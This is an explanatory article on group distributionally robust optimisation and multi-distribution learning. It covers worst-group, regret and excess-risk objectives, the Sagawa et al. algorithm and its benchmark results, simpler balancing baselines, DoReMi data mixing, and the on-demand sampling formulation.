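# Group distributionally robust optimisation and multi-distribution learning: worst-group objectives, shared ground truth and related groups

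## Groups, losses and what "worst" is measured against

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a single machine learning model to do as well as possible on whichever group it performs worst on. A group might be the patients of one hospital, the users of one kind of phone or the people in one age band. Multi-distribution learning is the branch of learning theory that treats each group as a separate source of data and studies how many examples a learner needs from these sources to do well on all of them. Both subjects arose because ordinary training minimises the average error over everybody, and a model with a low average error can still do badly on a small group.

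The instruction to "do well on the worst-served group" is incomplete until someone decides how to measure service. A group whose labels are close to random will have a high error under every model. Whether that group counts as badly served depends on what its error is compared with, and different comparisons can lead to different choices of model.

### Learning from a single group

The standard theory begins with a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical images, where x is a scan and y is 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it doesn't. P combines a marginal, which is the distribution of inputs (here, which scans turn up and how often), and a conditional, which is the distribution of the label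 given the input. Two hospitals might differ only in the marginal, because one sees older patients but both would give the same scan the same diagnosis. Or they might see identical patients and differ in the conditional, because their radiologists use different criteria for the abnormality. Unlabelled scans on their own are evidence only about the marginal.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In classification it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Squared error is common for numerical labels, and cross-entropy for predicted probabilities. The expected loss of a model f is its average loss over the whole distribution P. We can't compute it because we don't know P. The empirical loss is the average over the n labelled examples we have.

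The learner picks from a model class F, such as all linear classifiers or all the networks that one architecture allows. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means taking the model in F with the smallest empirical loss. This works if a small empirical loss is good evidence of a small expected loss, which it isn't when F is so flexible that some model in it would fit almost any labels. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in F can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for the rules on a number line that answer 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, d is 3. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) restates the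 classical theorem that a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable exactly when d is finite, in which case ERM learns it.

"Learnable" here means that some finite number of examples is enough, whatever P is, to get within ε of the best expected loss in F with high probability. This number is the sample complexity, and it depends heavily on whether F contains a perfect model. In the realizable case, some model in F makes no errors, and ERM needs about d/ε examples. The agnostic case drops that assumption, and ERM needs about d/ε² examples. Both figures, which appear for example in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), leave out logarithmic factors and a term for the required confidence. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ERM needs roughly 1,000 examples in the realizable case and 100,000 in the agnostic case.

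The gap exists because one mistake is enough to rule out a candidate only if a perfect model exists. In that case, a candidate with an error rate above ε will probably make a mistake within a few multiples of 1/ε examples. If every model errs, the learner has to distinguish between similar error rates, such as 30% and 31%. The sampling noise in an error rate estimated from n examples shrinks only as 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

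### How an average hides a group

Now let there be k groups with distributions P_1 to P_k, and write L_i(f) for the expected loss of model f on group i. Suppose group 1 is 90% of the population and group 2 is 10%. Model 1 loses 0.05 on the large group and 0.40 on the small one. Model 2 loses 0.10 and 0.15. The averages are

- model 1: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085
- model 2: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.105

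so anyone training for the average should take model 1, although it is wrong about the small group 40% of the time. Nothing has gone wrong with the optimisation. The small group simply has little weight, and an improvement of 0.25 for a tenth of the people doesn't pay for a loss of 0.05 for the rest. If the small group made up more than a sixth of the population, the ranking would flip, with both models exactly as they were.

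Gaps this wide can also occur in practice. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, usually matching the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in its worst group. A network that relies on the background to classify the bird is right on most of the training images but fails on the few where the two don't match.

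The obvious repair is to judge a model by its worst-group loss, the largest of L_1(f) to L_k(f). In the example above model 1 scores 0.40 and model 2 scores 0.15, so model 2 wins. The smallest worst-group loss that any single model in F can reach is OPT:

OPT = min over f in F of max over i of L_i(f)

Group DRO trains a model to minimise the worst-group loss. This loss is also an upper bound on the model's loss on any mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them. Model 2's loss is therefore at most 0.15 on any population made up of these two groups, whatever their proportions.

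### Loss, regret and excess risk

Worst-group loss compares every group with zero, and zero may be out of reach for some of them. Let L*_i be the best-in-class loss of group i, meaning the smallest loss any model in F achieves on that group when it has no other group to worry about. The regret of f on group i is L_i(f) − L*_i. Excess risk goes a step further and compares f with the best predictor of any kind, inside F or not. It is therefore the regret plus whatever the group loses because F is too limited. (The names vary. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, write "excess risk" for the regret just defined, since "regret" already has another meaning in online learning.)

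Suppose we compare two models, f and g, on two groups whose best-in-class losses are 0.30 and 0.02. The last row of the table also assumes that some predictor outside F could reach a loss of 0.05 on group 1, but that no predictor can do better than 0.02 on group 2.

| | Model f | Model g | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on group 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | f |
| Loss on group 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | g |
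| Worst-group loss | 0.31 | 0.33 | f |
| Worst regret | 0.23 | 0.03 | g |
| Worst excess risk | 0.26 | 0.28 | f |

By worst-group loss, f is better, because group 1 has the larger loss under both models and f's loss there is 0.02 lower. The maximum does not reflect f's extra loss of 0.20 on group 2. By regret, g is better, because both models are close to the floor on group 1 (f is 0.01 above it and g is 0.03 above it), but f is 0.23 above the floor on group 2. By excess risk, f is better again, because under the added assumption the floor of 0.30 on group 1 was due to a limitation of F, not to the group itself.

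The choice of reference matters for a maximum over groups but not for an average. As Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, subtracting a fixed number from each group's loss shifts every model's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, choose excess risk because, if one task has a much higher minimum achievable loss than another, minimising the maximum raw loss may solve only that task.

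### The argument from label noise

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) argues for training on regret because label noise can differ from group to group. Its method, minimax regret optimisation, looks for the model in F whose largest regret is smallest.

The problem is easiest to see with squared error. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard decomposition of expected squared loss. The loss of f on a group equals the average squared distance between f(x) and the true mean label at x, plus the average variance of the label around that mean. The variance term doesn't depend on f. Within one group it is a constant, so minimising squared loss is a good way to find the true mean. But the constant differs across groups, so a group can have the highest loss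 because its labels are noisy, not because f predicts it badly.

Agarwal and Zhang give a small example of this. Group 1 always yields 0.1, and group 2 is a fair coin that yields 0 or 1. The task is to guess a number close to both means (0.1 and 0.5) under squared loss, and F contains only the guesses 0.3 and 0.6. The guess 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on group 1 and 0.29 on group 2, while the guess 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The coin's variance accounts for 0.25 of each group 2 loss. Minimising worst-group loss selects 0.6, because its worst loss is 0.26 and that of 0.3 is 0.29. But 0.6 does much worse than 0.3 on group 1, so its worst regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the guess 0.3.

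Their general guarantee takes the same form. They assume one training sample of size n and a family of test distributions, each a reweighting of the training distribution by a factor of at most B. The learned model's regret on every test distribution is at most the best achievable worst-case regret plus a term of order B/√n. So if a single model is close to optimal on every distribution, the learned model nearly matches it on each one, quiet or noisy. The corresponding guarantee for worst-case loss only bounds the loss on a quiet distribution by the level of loss on the noisiest one. With squared loss and a convex model class, the extra term in the regret guarantee shrinks faster, like B/n, if some model has regret near zero on every distribution, because the difference between two models' losses fluctuates less than either loss does. Under the same conditions, the rate for worst-case loss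 is still 1/√n.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, trace the criterion to statistical decision theory and apply it to data already sorted into groups, including kidney transplant records from hundreds of centres. They warn that group DRO can reduce to fitting the group with the largest unavoidable loss, regardless of how the model performs on the others.

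Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that regret isn't always the better guide, and give a counterexample in which F has three models. The first loses 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2. The second loses 0.5 and 0.9. The third loses slightly more than 0.5, say 0.51, and 0.4. Minimising worst-group loss selects the third model, which looks like the sensible choice. Minimising worst regret selects the second, whose worst regret is 0.50 against the third's 0.51, and so accepts an extra loss of 0.5 on group 2 to save 0.01 on group 1. This happens because regret on group 1 is measured against the first model's loss of zero. That model is useless on group 2, so regret penalises the other two for missing a standard that no acceptable model could meet. Agarwal and Zhang expect this problem when the groups' best models are very different, possibly because of overfitting.

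Another, simpler objection to regret is that a group's best achievable loss can be high because its inputs are poor. Konti and colleagues study patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that, for the same population, recording additional tests can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, as long as the model is free to ignore them. A clinic that runs few tests can therefore have low regret, and count as well served, even if a third of its diagnoses are wrong. Regret is still a reasonable guide for a training algorithm, which can't order more tests, but it would be a bad basis for telling patients that they are well served.

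### What the reference costs

Worst-group loss can be estimated directly from labelled data. Regret also requires L*_i for every group, and L*_i is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues show that for convex losses the number of additional samples needed is small. Their simplest procedure first trains a separate model on each group with T samples, then estimates that model's loss with T fresh samples, and finally uses T more samples per group to solve the minimax problem with the estimates plugged in. For k groups, this takes 3kT samples in total. Reaching an error of ε requires on the order of k log k/ε² samples, close to the known lower bound of k/ε² for worst-group loss itself.

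Classification with a rich model class can require more examples. Fitting each of k groups separately in the agnostic case takes about kd/ε² labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) prove in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that even when one labelling rule in F is best for every group and the noise is bounded, matching each group's own unknown best error requires on the order of k√d/ε additional examples. This term disappears if the target is a single error level common to all groups, and it exceeds the rest of their bound only when d is above 1/ε², which is 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Hastings and colleagues note that fitting a best model per group also makes the running time of minimax regret increase linearly with the number of groups, and they propose a different objective for squared loss partly to avoid this.

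Konti and colleagues prove that only the spread of the errors in the reference losses L*_i matters, meaning the largest error minus the smallest. If every estimate of L*_i is 0.05 too high, every estimated regret falls by 0.05 and the same model minimises the worst regret. If the errors differ by at most s, the chosen model's true worst regret is at most s above the best possible.

The errors do differ for small groups. In one of the team's medical datasets, 920 heart patients from four hospitals, the reference for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients was 0.238 before a safety margin for its uncertainty cut it to 0.076. Training on regret gave a worst regret of 0.276, worse than the 0.197 from group DRO with the same network. The comparison is a little circular because the scoring used the same unreliable references, and on raw worst-group loss the regret-trained model was slightly ahead (0.558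 against 0.589). On synthetic data, where the team could compute each group's optimal loss, training on regret usually gave a clearly lower worst regret (for example, 0.387 against 0.508), though the two methods were almost level when the group sizes were extremely unequal.

### When a group has no labels

The discussion so far has assumed that every group has labels, which is often not the case. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, describe a platform that trains a filter for harmful content. Human raters can label only a small amount each day, and the filter has to work across hundreds of groups that combine attributes such as sex and location. Every group has plenty of unlabelled posts, but only some have plenty of labels. Awasthi and colleagues add that the groups with few labels tend to be the noisy ones, because annotators disagree about them more often.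 Regret would therefore be most useful for the groups whose lowest achievable loss is hardest to estimate.

If a group has inputs but no labels, the learner can't compute L_i(f) for any model, or L*_i, even if it knows the marginal exactly. More unlabelled data won't help by itself. If group 2's true labelling rule could be either h or its exact opposite, and group 1's labels are the same in both cases, the learner sees identical data either way. Any model's errors on group 2 under the two rules add up to 1, so in one of the two cases the model is wrong at least half the time on that group. If F contains both rules, the model's regret on group 2 in that case is also at least one half.

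When a group has inputs but few or no labels, labels from other groups can make up for the missing ones only if some assumption connects the groups. The assumption might be that a single rule is correct for all groups, or only that the best model for one group does tolerably well on another.

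## Training a model for its worst group

Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to minimise its largest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions that it might face after training. The set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. A large ball contains many distributions that will never occur, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that training against them can make a model much too pessimistic. They instead use the set of all mixtures of k known groups. This set includes distributions far from the training data, such as a population made up entirely of the rarest group, but only the proportions of the groups can change.

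### From mixtures to a single group

Let q_1 to q_k be the proportions of the groups in a mixture. None of them is negative and they add up to 1. The possible proportions form a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. Each corner of the simplex is a population with only one group in it. Group DRO solves

min over f in F of max over q of [q_1 L_1(f) + … + q_k L_k(f)]

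For a fixed model f, the expression in brackets is linear in q, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight. Model 1 in the earlier example, with losses of 0.05 and 0.40, has a loss of 0.05 + 0.35 q_2 on a mixture, which is largest at q_2 = 1. The inner maximum is therefore the worst-group loss, and the value of the whole problem is OPT.

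This suggests a simple training method that finds the worst group at every step and trains only on that group. Oren and colleagues used a similar method in 2019, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. If two groups have nearly equal losses, a tiny change in the model can switch all the training from one to the other.

### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every group and changes it gradually. It starts from some model with parameters θ and, for example, equal weights, and then repeats four steps:

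1. Draw a group i, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example from P_i.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_i by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all k weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change θ by −η_θ q_i ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, its guess at the label, and is trained under squared loss. Group 1's label is always 0 and group 2's is always 1. If group 1 is 90% of the population, ERM gives θ = 0.1, with a loss of 0.01 on group 1 and 0.81 on group 2. The worst-group loss is smallest at θ = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Suppose group DRO starts from the ERM answer with η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1, and draws first from group 2 and then from group 1.

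| | Loss on the example | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| After the draw from group 2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.225 |
| After the draw from group 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.210 |

In the first update, group 2's weight grows by a factor of e^0.81 ≈ 2.25, from 0.5 to 1.12. Dividing by the new sum of the weights, 1.62, gives 0.69. The gradient is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × 1.8 ≈ 0.125. In the second update, group 1's loss is so small that its weight hardly changes, and θ falls by 0.014. After one draw from each group, θ has risen from 0.10 to 0.21. While θ is below 0.5, group 2 has the larger weight and the larger gradient, so θ keeps rising on average.

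For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee about the average of the models from all T steps. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B_ℓ, its gradient is never longer than B_∇, and θ never has length above B_Θ. Then the expected gap between the averaged model's worst-group loss and OPT is at most

2k √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log k) / T)

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The factor of k in front also makes it expensive to add groups: if all three constants equal 1, a guaranteed gap of 0.1 takes about 27,000 steps for two groups and 1.3 million for ten. (Methods that choose which group to sample next have much better guarantees.)

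Linear regression allows faster methods. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, Manoj and Patel (2026) get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best worst-group error. For k groups, their method solves about k^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) systems of linear equations, or fewer if the data has fewer independent features than groups. The standard interior-point method needs about √k systems. Listing every group twice makes the interior-point method's bound worse, even though it doesn't change the problem.

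The guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues requires convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Theory for nonconvex losses so far covers only very simple cases. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a single neuron under squared loss and proves that its result is within a constant factor of the best possible, which is a weaker guarantee than getting within any chosen ε of the best.

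### Objectives between the average and the worst group

Some users of group DRO don't want all the weight to end up on one group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which treats scans from four medical centres as four groups, adds a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) does the same when training a speech model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

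With this penalty, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_i/λ). For two groups with losses of 0.05 and 0.40, the group with the higher loss gets 97% of the weight at λ = 0.1 but only 59% at λ = 1. But a model that minimises the penalised objective can have a worst-group loss up to λ log k above OPT, which is 0.14 for four groups at λ = 0.1.

Manoj and Patel study another compromise, which raises each group's squared-error loss to the power p/2 and averages over the groups. At p = 2 this is the plain average. As p grows, the largest loss dominates the average, and once p passes about log k the result is close to that of group DRO.

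### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known misleading correlation. They defined a group as a combination of the label and an attribute that shouldn't affect it. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and the smallest is waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is much more common in contradictions. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, consists of pairs in which the second sentence contains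 a negation word but follows from the first.

They fine-tuned ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both standard networks at the time, and varied the regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One variant penalised large network parameters at least 1,000 times as strongly as usual. Another stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

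| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, because both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. If a model's training loss is near zero on all the data, it is near zero on the worst group too, so the model is already close to optimal for both objectives. The algorithm then multiplies each group's weight by about e^0 = 1, which leaves it almost unchanged, and the gradients that the weights scale are close to zero. The networks did badly on new photographs of blond men even though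 they classified the ones in the training set perfectly.

A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With strong regularisation on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

The early-stopping row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because stopping early made ERM worse. With each method tuned separately, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM. The figures were 88.9% and 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

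Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_i to the training loss of each group, where n_i is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that they tune. At C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. Because the added term doesn't depend on the model, it affects training only through the group weights, keeping the small group's weight high until its training loss is well below the others. In ERM it would have no effect. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4 the small groups improved further, but the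 large ones got worse.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

An alternative to group DRO is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, there is always a fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. In their experiments, sampling all groups with equal frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, slightly below group DRO, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM.

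In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) disputed that group DRO had much of an advantage. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, with five runs of each, and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. One of their simple methods samples the groups equally often. Another, subsampling, discards data until every group is the same size as the smallest. Worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

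| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The three methods that train with group labels showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

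The ERM row weakens the original comparison just as much. ERM reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA here, but 47.8% in 2019. Both teams picked the ERM model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the wider search over settings probably explains much of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues picked models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points for both ERM and group DRO. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing models than for training them.

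MultiNLI is the best evidence for group DRO. Data loss alone doesn't explain why subsampling does worse there than on Waterbirds, since it keeps only about 4% of MultiNLI and about 5% of Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the correlations in the two datasets explain the difference. Backgrounds are a useful shortcut for nearly every Waterbirds image, so removing that shortcut helps enough to justify discarding most of the data. Negation words appear in only a small share of MultiNLI examples, so removing that shortcut helps less, but subsampling still discards most of the data. Group DRO can adjust for a mild correlation without discarding any.

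*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) raised a second challenge when it found that networks trained by ERM do learn what the birds look like. One such network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds test images but 93.7% on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Its last layer was giving too much weight to the background. The paper's method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only that layer, training the new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. It scored 92.9% on Waterbirds (the published group DRO result was 91.4%), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%).

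Those results need group labels only for the held-out data, which means much less labelling. But the comparison with group DRO isn't quite even, because the new last layer is trained on held-out examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, those examples are also split evenly between backgrounds by design, which real validation data rarely would be. The method also depends on the network having already learned the right features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can improve worst-group accuracy but still leaves the model susceptible to misleading correlations.

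A more recent comparison, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), used five image datasets and made the task much harder for every method by cutting four of them to 1,000 images each. This left 8 training images and 2 validation images in the smallest groups. With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models became unreliable. Methods based on explanations of what the network had used in each image generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the change was justified, and adds the unjustified cases to the training data. There is reason for caution, because Bender had proposed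 the distillation method in 2023 and the study applied group DRO to a network that was already biased instead of using it from the start.

Group DRO has not shown a general advantage over balancing the data, though it may be worth using when the misleading correlation is mild. Neither approach is reliable when a group has only a handful of examples. Group DRO is fairly tolerant of imperfect group labels. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

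### Uncertainty inside each group

All these methods treat a group's training examples as the group itself. A hospital's records of 100 patients give only a rough picture of its P_i, and its patients may change later. The C/√n adjustment allows for small samples, but not for how the data might differ. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) returns to the ball and puts one around each group's data. Distance is measured by the Wasserstein metric, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Training then minimises the model's loss under the worst mixture of groups, with each group represented by the worst distribution in its ball.

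Searching a whole ball is impractical for a neural network, so the team instead lets each training example move and subtracts a penalty from its loss, equal to γ times a measure of how far it moved. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on each example to increase this penalised loss. It then averages the results within each group, updates the group weights exponentially as before, and takes a gradient step on the model.

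Suppose an example's loss rises with slope s as the example moves, and a move of size δ incurs a penalty of γδ². The most damaging move is s/(2γ), which adds s²/(4γ) to the penalised loss. With γ = 5, this is 0.05 for a slope of 1 and 0.20 for a slope of 2. A group with low training loss can therefore gain weight because small changes in its data would raise the loss. The objective may also still provide a training signal for a model that fits all its training data. The drawback is the extra computation, since every example needs its own series of gradient steps each time the model changes.

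### Choosing the text for a language model

Language models train on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and developers must decide how much of each to use. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind and Stanford, uses group DRO to choose these proportions, treating each source as a group. The method trains a small reference model on the default proportions, and then a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO. The loss for each source is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative differences on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) counted as zero. The method then discards the proxy and uses the group weights, averaged over the proxy's training, as the proportions for training a large model.

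Subtracting the reference loss makes this close to training on regret. The reference loss only roughly approximates L*_i, because it comes from one model trained on a mixture and not from the best model for each source.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, using two small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of medical papers from PubMed Central from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model, trained on these new proportions, predicted held-out text from all 22 sources better than a model trained on the default proportions. It was also 6.5 points more accurate on average over five language tasks, and matched the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training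 the large one.

A model can improve on a source even when that source loses nearly all its share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text is also quick to fit because a new network's nearly uniform guesses are already close. They suggest that training on the text in between helps with everything else.

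A 1-billion-parameter proxy model trained with group DRO did worse in all 22 sources than an ordinary model of the same size, but the source weights it produced still improved the 8-billion-parameter model in every source. Xie and colleagues suspect that, for larger models, scaling the gradients as group DRO does works less well than changing how often each source appears in training.

Later tests of DoReMi have been less favourable, and its results depend heavily on the reference model. In the largest training runs of *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), DoReMi led to a loss of 1.20 on a set of programming problems when the reference model had trained on sources in proportion to their size, but 3.74 when it had trained on equal shares. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports better accuracy on downstream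 tasks for its own mixtures than for earlier methods, including DoReMi.

In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi lowered the average log perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a model with 3 billion parameters from 3.409 to 3.358. It also raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 25.17% to 25.62%, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because guessing among the four options gives 25%. In the same comparison, DoReMi favoured sources with plenty of text, while a rival method gave more weight to small ones. A method built on a worst-group objective can thus reduce the share of minority sources, because it weights each source by how much is left to learn from it, not by how rare it is.

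Group DRO has been used more directly in fine-tuning. *STaR-DRO* (2026) modifies the weighting so that only groups with excess loss gain weight, up to a limit. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, it gave a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine groups tested. Standard group DRO also improved on ordinary fine-tuning at this size, but the modified version's losses were lower still, by an average of 34.4%. So the trouble that Xie and colleagues had with larger proxies doesn't seem to be a general effect of size, at least when the model has already been pretrained.

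Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use groups that change during training. They train a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and group the problems by how often the model has recently solved them. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest average loss, and a problem moves to another group as the model gets better at it. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 9% to 13% relative to training with equal weights. The groups are levels of difficulty rather than populations to protect, and the gains are in average performance. The team uses group DRO to decide where to direct training effort, much as DoReMi does.

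## Learning several distributions as a two-player game

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues samples every group equally often, and the number of steps in its guarantee grows with the square of k, the number of groups. Equal sampling is wasteful when some groups are easy. If a model already reads one hospital's scans well, labelling another thousand does little for the hospital where it performs worst. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can choose which group to draw from next.

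Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, state the problem as follows. There are k unknown distributions. The learner can request a labelled example from any P_i, and can base the choice of i on all the examples so far. It then returns a model f that must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

max over i of L_i(f) ≤ OPT + ε

The sample complexity is the total number of requests over all groups.

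The problem assumes nothing about how the groups' labels relate, but a learner can still succeed because the target depends on how much the groups conflict. If two groups have the same inputs but opposite labels, every model's errors on them add up to 1. OPT is then at least 1/2, and random guessing meets the target. A successful model may therefore be useless, since success means only that no model in F would have done much better on its worst group.

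### Three fields with the same objective

In 2017, Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced collaborative learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, contribute data and want one model that has a low error for each of them. In 2019, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed agnostic federated learning, which uses data spread over many devices to train a model that does well on any mixture of the devices' data. As in group DRO, this means minimising the worst-group loss. According to Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, researchers had studied the three problems without recognising that they were equivalent.

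The fields usually differ in the following ways.

| | Collaborative learning | Group DRO | Agnostic federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Parties that pool data | Populations or places of use | Devices |
| Model class | Finite, or of finite VC dimension | Convex set of parameters | Convex set of parameters |
| Data | Drawn on demand | Fixed | Fixed |
| Error studied | Test error | Training error | Test error |
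| Output | Randomised model or majority vote | Single model | Single model |

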